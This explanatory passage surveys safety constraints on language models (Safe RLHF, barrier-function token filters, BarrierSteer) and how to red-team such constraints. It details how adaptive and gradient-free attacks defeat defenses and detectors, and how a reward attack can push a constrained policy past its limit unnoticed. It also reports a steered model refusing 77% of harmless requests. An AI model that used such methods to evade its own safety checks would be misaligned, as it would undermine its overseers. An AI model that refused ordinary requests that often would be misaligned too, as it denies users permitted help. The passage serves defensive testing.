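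Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less did too little to reduce harm, and weights of 5 or more did too little to improve helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but did worse than the multiplier when GPT-4 judged the responses. This agrees with the evidence against fixed linear weights in other settings, though a finer search between 0.5 and 5 might have narrowed the gap.

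The multiplier has its own weakness. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, gives the update as

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · J

where J is the average excess cost and α is the multiplier's learning rate. The logarithm keeps λ positive, but it also makes a small λ slow to recover. With α = 0.1 and a constant excess of 0.5, λ needs about 2,000 updates to climb from 0.01 to 1, whereas the plain rule needs about 20. If a model stays within its limit long enough for λ to decay and then finds a rewarding kind of harmful answer, the penalty may arrive late.

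Several successors to Safe RLHF change the form of the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF offers no formal assurance that the trained model meets its limit, and adds a constraint that must hold with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes SafeDPO, which solves the constrained problem by supervised learning, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs, making it harder for refusals to offset dangerous answers. The paper's own method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and balances reward against cost during generation.

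### Filtering the next token

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, applied a control barrier function to text generation. Before the language model picks its next token, the filter adds each likely candidate to the text and has a classifier score the result. It keeps a candidate only if

h(text with the new token) ≥ γ · h(text so far)

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1 (not a discount factor). It gives every other token a probability of zero and rescales the rest, which is the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that satisfies the condition. With γ = 0 the filter only stops the score from becoming negative. With γ = 1 the score can never fall.

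In *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) tried to make the language model Llama 3 8B write positive text. They defined h as a sentiment classifier's score for "positive" minus the higher of its scores for "neutral" and "negative". The model continued 50 five-token openings, chosen because the classifier rated them positive but rated their unfiltered continuations not positive. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then rated the results from 0 to 1.

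| Setting | Positiveness | Naturalness | Seconds per token | Rejected tokens per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.242 | 0.375 | 0.114 | 0 |
| γ = 0 | 0.368 | 0.358 | 0.141 | 368 |
| γ = 0.4 | 0.363 | 0.364 | 0.137 | 469 |
| γ = 0.8 | 0.385 | 0.327 | 0.140 | 575 |
| γ = 1 | 0.660 | 0.324 | 0.548 | 10,500 |

For γ up to 0.8, the filter slowed generation only slightly and made the text somewhat less natural. By design, it kept every text's classifier score positive at every step, but GPT-5-mini's average rating stayed below 0.4. One accepted text only mentions attending church. With γ = 1 the rating was much higher, but generation took nearly five times as long as without a filter, and one text ended in a string of cheerful hashtags. Such hashtags can easily raise a sentiment score, so the filter may have pushed the model toward features the classifier happens to score highly as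 well as toward positive writing.

Part of the problem is that the classifier was trained on complete texts but has to score fragments. The filter may block a sentence that opens with criticism before it can end in praise. Miyaoka and Inoue therefore tested a version that evaluates three tokens at a time. With two candidate continuations per step, none of its texts failed the positivity test, compared with 30% for a method that simply keeps the better-scoring candidate. The filtered texts also scored higher for naturalness (0.72 compared with 0.59).

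Looking only a short way ahead is also risky, like ignoring a vehicle's stopping distance, because each token may pass while the text approaches a point where every natural continuation is bad. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) makes a similar criticism of earlier control methods, which it calls reactive or restricted to a narrow view of the model's state. It proposes reachability analysis, a technique from robotics that estimates early whether a trajectory could become unsafe.

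### Steering the model's internal state

Scoring hundreds of candidate texts is wasteful if the language model's internal state already indicates where a response is going. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents BarrierSteer, a method that uses small neural networks as h. These networks take as input the hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer of the model computes at each token. They are trained on responses labeled safe or unsafe as a whole, so even the harmless tokens in an unsafe response count as unsafe.

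At layer 20, the filter treats the change in the hidden state since the previous token as the requested action. If that change violates the barrier condition, the filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies it, using a closed-form solution like the one for the robot. To enforce several barriers at once, it combines them into a smooth function that is never higher than the lowest barrier. With 14 barriers and a smoothing constant of 100, the combined value is at most about 0.03 below the lowest.

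Tran and colleagues measured how often hostile prompts produced harmful responses, as judged by a separate classifier. The training data included the same kinds of attack as the standard attacks, but with requests for different harmful behaviors. The adaptive attack was not in the training data and optimized its prompts against the defended model. Each cell gives the percentage first without BarrierSteer, then with it.

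| Model | Standard attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Math problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 19.6 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 1.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 24.8 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

On Gemma, the constraint held against the standard attacks, but the adaptive attack still succeeded about half the time, with large differences between training runs. Testing with only the standard attacks would therefore have made the constraint look more reliable than it was. On Llama2, the same method nearly eliminated successful attacks of both kinds.

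Tran and colleagues report that BarrierSteer preserves the models' usefulness, which is fair for three of the four models, but Qwen2 lost almost half of its math score. Steering ten times more gently didn't restore the score, and three other steering methods caused a similar drop, so the strength of the correction is probably not the cause. BarrierSteer added only 2.4 milliseconds for each token that needed steering, while the closest earlier method took at least 140.

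The constant α in the barrier condition sets how strongly the filter corrects an unsafe state. On Qwen2, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 24.8% to 2.7%. But the model then refused 77% of harmless requests in a test of excessive caution, up from 29%, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56% to 38%. Much of the improvement against attacks therefore comes from the model refusing more requests of all kinds and becoming less capable overall.

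### Proofs about idealized models

BarrierSteer assumes the hidden state moves as the filter directs. Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, model the network's dynamics more fully. They treat its layers as moments in time, so each token's internal representation moves continuously from the first layer to the last. In their model, h is a fixed threshold minus the toxicity score of the last token's representation, the one that determines the next word. The controller changes only the first token.

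The first token affects the last one indirectly, through the attention mechanism that passes information between tokens. The action therefore changes how fast h changes, rather than h itself, just as acceleration changes a vehicle's speed toward a wall rather than its distance from it. Silvestre and colleagues proved that for almost any attention parameters, a safe control exists at each point as long as the toxicity score is smooth and has a nonzero slope near the limit. They expect the extra computation to be modest, but they did not design a controller or run any experiments, so the effect on text quality is unknown.

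How well a continuous model describes a real network depends on the number of layers. In *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) explain that enough layers and suitable weights can make the error as small as desired for a simpler type of network. A deployed model has a fixed number of layers, and nobody chose its weights to make this approximation accurate.

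The proof also allows the toxicity score to come arbitrarily close to the limit. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a margin ε by bringing back a barrier that grows without bound:

V = log(h/(h − ε))

V tends to infinity as h falls to ε, so in the idealized model h never reaches ε. If h drops below a chosen level above ε, the filter brings it back up to that level. This holds only where the controller can still influence the score and if h is not falling too quickly at the start.

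Singh and colleagues simulated a network with two tokens, each a point on a circle. Over 150 trials, the median closest approach to the toxicity limit was 0.34 with the steep barrier, compared with 0.08 with the ordinary one. The average control effort was 24.2, about 56 times the ordinary barrier's 0.43. In 1.3% of trials, the network still broke the margin of 0.1, though it never crossed the toxicity limit itself. Singh and colleagues suspect that the simulation's time steps were too coarse for a condition so steep near the margin, the same difficulty that steep barriers cause in training. With a worst-case disturbance of size 0.1 added to the control signal, 18% of trials crossed the toxicity limit, compared with 55% for the ordinary barrier. At twice that size, the figures were 65% and 78%.

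### What the guarantees cover

The proofs for these filters concern the score that defines h, so they don't cover any harm that the score misses. Miyaoka and Inoue define the safe set as all desirable texts and state that their condition guarantees the output stays in it, but they acknowledge that it is generally difficult to build a scorer that perfectly separates desirable from undesirable texts. They respond that a filter is easy to replace. If someone discovers a flaw in the scorer, the operator can switch the filter off or correct it without retraining the language model, though this doesn't help anyone find flaws that are still unknown.

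Tran and colleagues are more careful. A conference abstract for their method, *BarrierSteer*, calls for safety mechanisms with "rigorous theoretical guarantees". In the full paper, they write that their guarantees depend on the learned barriers capturing the intended safety property. They add that the guarantees apply to hidden states and don't give worst-case assurance about the generated text. Singh and colleagues limit their claims even further, to the idealized model and its score, and make none about deployed language models.

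Probabilistic guarantees have the same limitation. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) claims to be the first to guarantee safety "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. In a constrained Markov decision process, this probability applies to the cost function the designer supplied. A high-confidence limit on a learned cost accounts for the risk that the test sample was unrepresentative, but more samples don't correct a cost model that misjudges a whole category of harm.

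A margin could compensate for the scorer's error if someone could bound that error. Singh and colleagues calculate this for a filter that has to use a smooth approximation of the real toxicity classifier. If the two scores never differ by more than 0.05 and the filter keeps a margin of 0.1, the real classifier's score stays at least 0.05 below the limit. The same arithmetic would apply to the difference between a classifier's score and actual harm. But the bound would have to hold for every text the model could produce, including the unusual ones that training or an attacker would favor because the classifier scores them wrongly. An accuracy of 86% on a test set is an average over typical responses, so it provides little evidence about unusual ones.

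## Testing the constraint against gradient-based and search-based attackers

Attacking a finished system is the direct way to find out how it handles unusual inputs. A gradient-based attacker uses the system's calculations to find which small change to the input would raise the constrained quantity fastest. A search-based attacker tries inputs and looks at the results. A steep penalty can stop a gradient-based attacker while making no difference to a search-based one.

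### A steep wall with an opening

Suppose an attacker controls one setting z between 0 and 1, and the system breaks its limit whenever z is above 0.95. The opening then covers 5% of the range. The attacker tries to raise a danger score that climbs from 0 to 1 around the edge of the opening:

s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(z − 0.95)))

where k is the steepness. The attack starts at z = 0.5. With k = 10, the slope there is about 0.11. Gradient-based attackers usually ignore the size of the slope and take steps of a fixed length in its direction, so with steps of 0.05 the attack is inside the opening by the tenth step. With k = 1,000, the slope at the start is about 10⁻¹⁹². Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds anything that small to zero, so the program has no direction to follow and the attack stalls, although the opening is exactly as wide as before. This is a masked gradient, one that is near zero, noisy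 or misleading and so hides a weakness without removing it.

Random search doesn't use the slope, so k makes no difference to it. Each random try has a 5% chance of landing in the opening, so the attacker needs 20 tries on average. Search gets harder as the number of settings grows. If a violation requires five settings above 0.95 at once, the chance per try is 0.05⁵, or one in 3.2 million, and a search at 1,000 tries per second takes about 53 minutes on average. With ten settings, the chance is about one in 10 trillion, and the same search takes over 300 years. A gradient-based attacker facing a gentle slope in every direction still needs only ten steps, because each gradient gives the slope for all the settings.

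These averages assume that the attacker learns only whether each try succeeded. If the attacker also learns which settings are already high enough, it can work out the settings one at a time, in about 100 tries instead of 3.2 million.

An attacker can also estimate a slope without calculating a gradient, by comparing scores at two points some distance apart. In the steep one-dimensional example, the score is almost exactly 1 at z = 0.96 and 0 at z = 0.04. The average slope between these points is about 1.1, and its sign gives the direction of the opening.

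### Masked gradients in image classifiers

Much of the evidence on masked gradients comes from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image with changes that a person wouldn't notice but that make the classifier give a wrong answer. The constraint is that the classifier should stay correct under any change of up to ε per pixel. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes, researchers usually set ε to 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated gradient steps on the image and moves every pixel back within the permitted range after each one. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still gets right under attack.

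In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at a leading conference that year, all of which their inventors had claimed would hold against attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

Some of the defenses included an operation with no usable gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in brightness usually leaves every digit the same, but occasionally flips one. Athalye and his coauthors ran the encoded network as usual, but replaced the encoding with a smooth function when they calculated the gradient. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong but still pointed in a useful direction.

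Other defenses added randomness, so each gradient came from a slightly different network. The attack averaged the gradients over many random draws. A few defenses ran such long calculations that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. One of these was PixelDefend, which uses a second network to shift each image toward the kind found in the training data. A simple approximation of that shift was enough to attack it.

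| Defense | What masks the gradient | Robust accuracy in the original evaluation | Robust accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Steps | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Steps | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | A long calculation | 46% | 9% |

The resizing figures are for ImageNet, a collection of larger photos, and the others are for CIFAR-10. Adversarial training attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the right answers for the altered images. Alone, it kept a robust accuracy of 47%, so adding thermometer encoding weakened the network. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained against a weak attack and couldn't adapt to a stronger one. A masked gradient therefore hinders the defender's own training as well as the attacker.

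### Attacks that do without gradients

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues attacked PixelDefend with a search method called SPSA in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). SPSA estimates the slope of a score by nudging every pixel up or down at random, comparing the result with the score for the opposite nudges, and averaging many such comparisons. In their version of the defense, robust accuracy fell from 75% under the strongest of the original attacks to about 10% under SPSA.

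Uesato and colleagues call the gap between the worst case and what a particular attack finds the system's "obscurity" to that attack. A good test result can come from low risk or high obscurity, and the result alone doesn't show which. For example, one denoising network had won a competition against more than 100 attacks whose designers didn't know which defense they would face. It scored 75% on images that fooled the undefended classifier. When Uesato and colleagues treated the denoiser and the classifier as a single network and ran ordinary PGD on it, accuracy was zero.

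They also tested a detector, which resembles a constraint more closely. A network estimated how typical each image was and flagged the unusual ones. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of normal images, it caught 99.7% of the adversarial ones. The attackers then added typicality to their objective. The altered images scored as more typical than the originals, and the detector caught none of them.

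Adversarial training did much better, with robust accuracy of 47% under gradient attacks and 51% under SPSA. Only 0.2% of images withstood the gradient attacks but not SPSA. This suggests that the gradients were informative and that 47% was close to the network's true robust accuracy.

Uesato and colleagues conclude that designers should look for systems that can be attacked efficiently. Adversarial training needs a new attack at every step, and gradient-free attacks are orders of magnitude less efficient, so it would be impractical for a network without useful gradients. The same reasoning counts against a constraint whose penalty is flat and then nearly vertical. A gentler slope gives an attacker more guidance, but it also lets the designer find weaknesses before an attacker does.

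### Attacks designed for the defense

By 2020, researchers tested nearly all new defenses against adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected 13 defenses from leading conferences and circumvented all of them.

Of the 13, k-Winners-Take-All is the most similar to a steep penalty. In each layer, it keeps only the largest values (the top 10% in the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked) and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image can alter which values survive, so the output stays roughly constant and then jumps. Its designers did this to make gradients useless. They reported a robust accuracy of 13.1% after normal training and 50.0% with adversarial training.

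Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to succeed only by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each of 100 steps, and accuracy fell to 0% and 0.16%. The jumps did make the attack require more computation, at 2 million gradient calculations per image, but almost every image still had a perturbation that fooled the model.

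Another of the 13 defenses compared the classifier's outputs with and without added noise and flagged images whose outputs changed too much. Its inventors claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks produce images that the classifier either labels with unusually high confidence or only barely misclassifies, and both kinds look suspicious. They instead altered each image until its outputs resembled those of an ordinary image from another class. After they also averaged over the noise, the defense detected none of the altered images.

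A third defense was so random that it misclassified unaltered images 5 to 10% of the time. An attacker could resubmit the same image until it was misclassified, which would take 10 to 20 tries on average.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since no single strategy worked against all 13 defenses. Language models have started to weaken this claim. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues built an agent that broke 75% of defenses written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. An agent with a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Models have become much better at programming since these March 2025 results, so the figures are a poor guide to what an automated attacker can do now.

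### Where image robustness stands

Image classifiers have become more robust to attack, but slowly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyzed 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models from 2018 to 2024. Their robust accuracy averaged 53.4% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The best model reached 75.3%, so it still misclassified about a quarter of the images under attack. It classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Across the 98 models, accuracy on unaltered images averaged 7.6 percentage points below that of an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture.

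*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews defenses and describes adversarial training as still robust in practice but hard to scale. Protection against one kind of alteration, it notes, doesn't carry over to others. It finds no defense that is scalable, provable and robust in practice across the attacks relevant to deployed systems.

### Attacks on constrained policies

A constrained policy has a reward and a limit, and an attacker can exploit either. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) attacked policies that had learned to control simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots. The training used PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier. The attacker could falsify the policy's observations slightly (by at most 0.05 in each number for the car) but could not change the robot or its surroundings.

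Liu and colleagues compared several goals for the attacker. One attack changed the policy's actions as much as possible whenever the risk of a violation was high. A second maximized the cost, and a third maximized the reward. The third works because an optimal policy already earns the highest reward possible within the limit, so if the attacker can raise its reward further, the policy must break the limit. This attack may also go unnoticed, since it helps the robot do its task and operators usually watch for falling performance.

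In the Car-Run task, a car earns reward for driving fast and incurs a cost if it exceeds a speed limit or leaves the track. The table gives average results by training method.

| Training method | Reward, no attack | Cost, no attack | Cost, action attack | Cost, cost attack | Cost, reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 561 | 0.16 | 3.7 | 184 | 184 |
| With random noise in the observations | 557 | 0 | 0.28 | 184 | 184 |
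| With a penalty on changes in the action | 534 | 0 | 0 | 13.8 | 11.8 |
| Adversarial, using the cost attack | 506 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial, using the reward attack | 498 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Without an attack, the standard policy almost never broke the limit. Under the reward attack, its cost rose to 184 while its reward rose from 561 to 625. Training with random noise appeared to work against the action attack but gave no protection against the other two, so a tester who used only the action attack would have approved a policy that fails almost completely under the others.

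In adversarial training, the policy acts on falsified observations throughout, and the falsification gradually increases. This kept the cost near zero but reduced the reward by 10 to 11%. The reward fell more on other tasks. On Car-Circle, where the car has to circle without leaving a safe area, adversarial training with the reward attack cut the standard policy's cost under that attack from 89 to 1.7, but the reward without an attack fell from 447 to 275. For the drone on the Run task, the cost under the reward attack stayed at 6 or higher with both forms of adversarial training.

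The reward attack raised the standard policy's reward in four of the six tasks. In the other two, both circling tasks, the reward fell sharply but the cost still rose. On some tasks, the reward attack also caused a higher cost than the cost attack, such as 121 compared with 66 for the four-legged robot on the Run task. An optimal cost attack would by definition cause the highest possible cost, so the one used here, which follows gradients through a learned estimate of future costs, didn't find the true worst case. This weakens Liu and colleagues' guarantee that a policy that stays within its limit under the optimal cost attack does so under every attack of the same size.

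They also derive bounds that don't depend on finding the worst attack. If the attacker falsifies a single observation, the expected cost rises by at most

2Lε(pC + γC/(1 − γ))

where ε is the size of the falsification, C is the largest cost of one step, p is the highest chance of entering an unsafe state on the next step and γ is the discount factor. L measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with the observation. With γ = 0.99, C = 1, ε = 0.05 and L = 1, the bound is about 10, when the largest possible total is 100. For an attack on every observation, the corresponding bound guarantees an increase of less than 1 only if L times ε is below about 0.00005. Few useful policies are that smooth.

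L, which measures how sharply a policy's action changes with its observations, matters when the penalty is steep. A policy that drives at full speed until just before the limit and then brakes hard has a large L near the limit, so a small speedometer error can change its action completely. Liu and colleagues also show that, in a task where breaking the limit earns more reward, an optimal policy uses its entire cost allowance, so even a weak attack can push it over the limit.

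### Learned adversaries in Go

The board game Go provides a test in which the attacker can only make legal moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters or gradients.

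The first adversary used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a fixed rule that let KataGo pass only when passing could not change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

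The rule was a hard constraint on one action, and KataGo never broke it. But when the researchers repeated the training against the protected program, the new adversary found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary was otherwise a weak player that amateurs could beat.

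KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of such a game, and often dropped sharply only one move before KataGo lost the ring, so the estimate gave little warning of the weakness. The adversary's estimate, which it had learned from playing, changed much more gradually. A search-based attacker that learns a smoother estimate like this can use it to guide the search instead of trying attacks blindly.

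More search at run time helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses:

- KataGo's developers had added positions from the ring attack to its training. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. After further training, using 8% of the computing power spent on the defense, the adversary won 92% of games with a slight variant of the same strategy.
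- The researchers alternated nine rounds of attack and defense. The final program beat every earlier adversary, but the next one won 90% of games. It had used 26% as much computing power as the defender.
- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, in case the old design had caused the weakness. A retrained adversary won 78% of games.

The defenses did make attacks harder. One new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the nine-round defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the research, reports that an attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 positions and 27% at 65,536.

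Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack takes little computing power. Over their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. They suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a program, if finding attacks took less computing power. But Go was supposed to be an easy case, since the rules are exact and the attacker has few moves to choose from.

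Later research on two other games also found that ordinary performance was a poor guide to performance under attack. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports a policy that scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with an adversarial partner. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) describes card-playing programs that were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The second result comes from one training run per program.

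### When a constraint withstands attack

The safest constraints come with a proof that covers every permitted input. Some defenses for image classifiers guarantee that no change up to a certain size can alter the answer, whatever method an attacker uses. But according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, one well-known method needs a lot of extra computing, and its guaranteed size is typically too small to cover all the changes people wouldn't notice. The guarantee also covers only the kind of input that the proof describes, as with proofs about control barrier functions.

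A tester can sometimes check every case. If a system has five settings with 20 possible values each, a computer can try all 3.2 million combinations. That number made random search slow, but the tester has to try them all only once. A small set of actions is not enough to make this possible, because the system may choose the wrong action in a rare situation. A Go program has at most a few hundred moves to choose from, but the game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. The rule about passing worked because the program could check it exactly in whichever position it faced.

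Limiting the number of tries can protect a system whose openings are small. An attacker with 1,000 tries has about a 0.03% chance of finding an opening of one in 3.2 million. If the opening is 5%, an attacker with ten tries has a 40% chance. The limit also has to apply to all attackers together, since a million people with 1,000 tries each would find the smaller opening about 300 times.

Query limits do not stop attackers who can practice on another system. One of Wang's coauthors, a Go expert, studied the ring adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a KataGo bot that the research team did not run. The coauthor also beat Leela Zero, a different program. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could learn an attack on an open system and use it against a closed one.

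Making each attack slower to compute is much weaker protection. Athalye and colleagues point out that if two defenses are otherwise equally robust, one that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

### A test procedure

The evidence from images, robots and Go suggests the following procedure.

1. State the claim precisely. It should name the measured quantity and its limit, the inputs an attacker may use, what the attacker knows and how many tries are allowed.
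2. Attack the whole system by gradient, including any filter or detector. Start from many random points and continue until more steps stop helping. Tramèr and colleagues note that repeating an attack from new starting points can often lower accuracy by 10% or more.
3. Where the system rounds, blocks or jumps, substitute a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Where it is random, average over the randomness.
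4. Attack it again by search, under the same limits. Include plain random sampling as well as a method such as SPSA. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a cheaper option for multi-agent games, a search called MADRID that finds situations in which a policy fails without training an opponent.
5. For a policy with a reward, run one attack that raises the cost and another that raises the reward.
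6. After every repair, train a new attacker against the repaired system. Keep at least one attacker out of the repair process for a final test.
7. Count an input as broken if any attack breaks it. If two attacks each succeed on a different 30% of inputs, the failure rate is 60%, although each attack alone suggests 30%.

The next table lists warning signs that an attack has failed for reasons unrelated to the strength of the constraint. Most of them come from Athalye and colleagues.

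| Warning sign | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A single gradient step works better than many | The longer attack is getting stuck |
| Search, or an attack built on another system, beats gradients with full access | The gradient is masked |
| Random sampling finds violations that gradients missed | The gradient is masked |
| Allowing larger changes to the input doesn't raise the success rate | The attack isn't using its freedom |
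| An attacker with no limit on the changes still fails | The attack is faulty, provided that some input is known to break the constraint |
| More steps don't help, and the loss jumps up and down | The surface is too jagged for a plain gradient |
| An attack on the reward causes more violations than one on the cost | The cost attack has missed the worst case |

A tester can also plant an opening of known size and check whether the attacks find it. If they miss it, their failure to find an opening in the real system is only weak evidence that none exists.

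The signs of gradient masking are more informative when they appear than when they don't. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticizes researchers for treating the five signs from 2018 as a sufficient test, because they don't cover every kind of masking. Automated checks have a similar weakness. One check in *Auto-ART* (2026) flagged 11 of 12 setups with known masking, which is encouraging, but the twelfth would have passed as safe.

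Random sampling can also miss small openings. As with test episodes, 3,000 tries without a violation suggest only that the openings cover less than about 0.1% of the inputs. In the example with five settings, the opening covers about 0.00003% of the inputs, yet an attacker with a usable gradient reaches it in ten steps.
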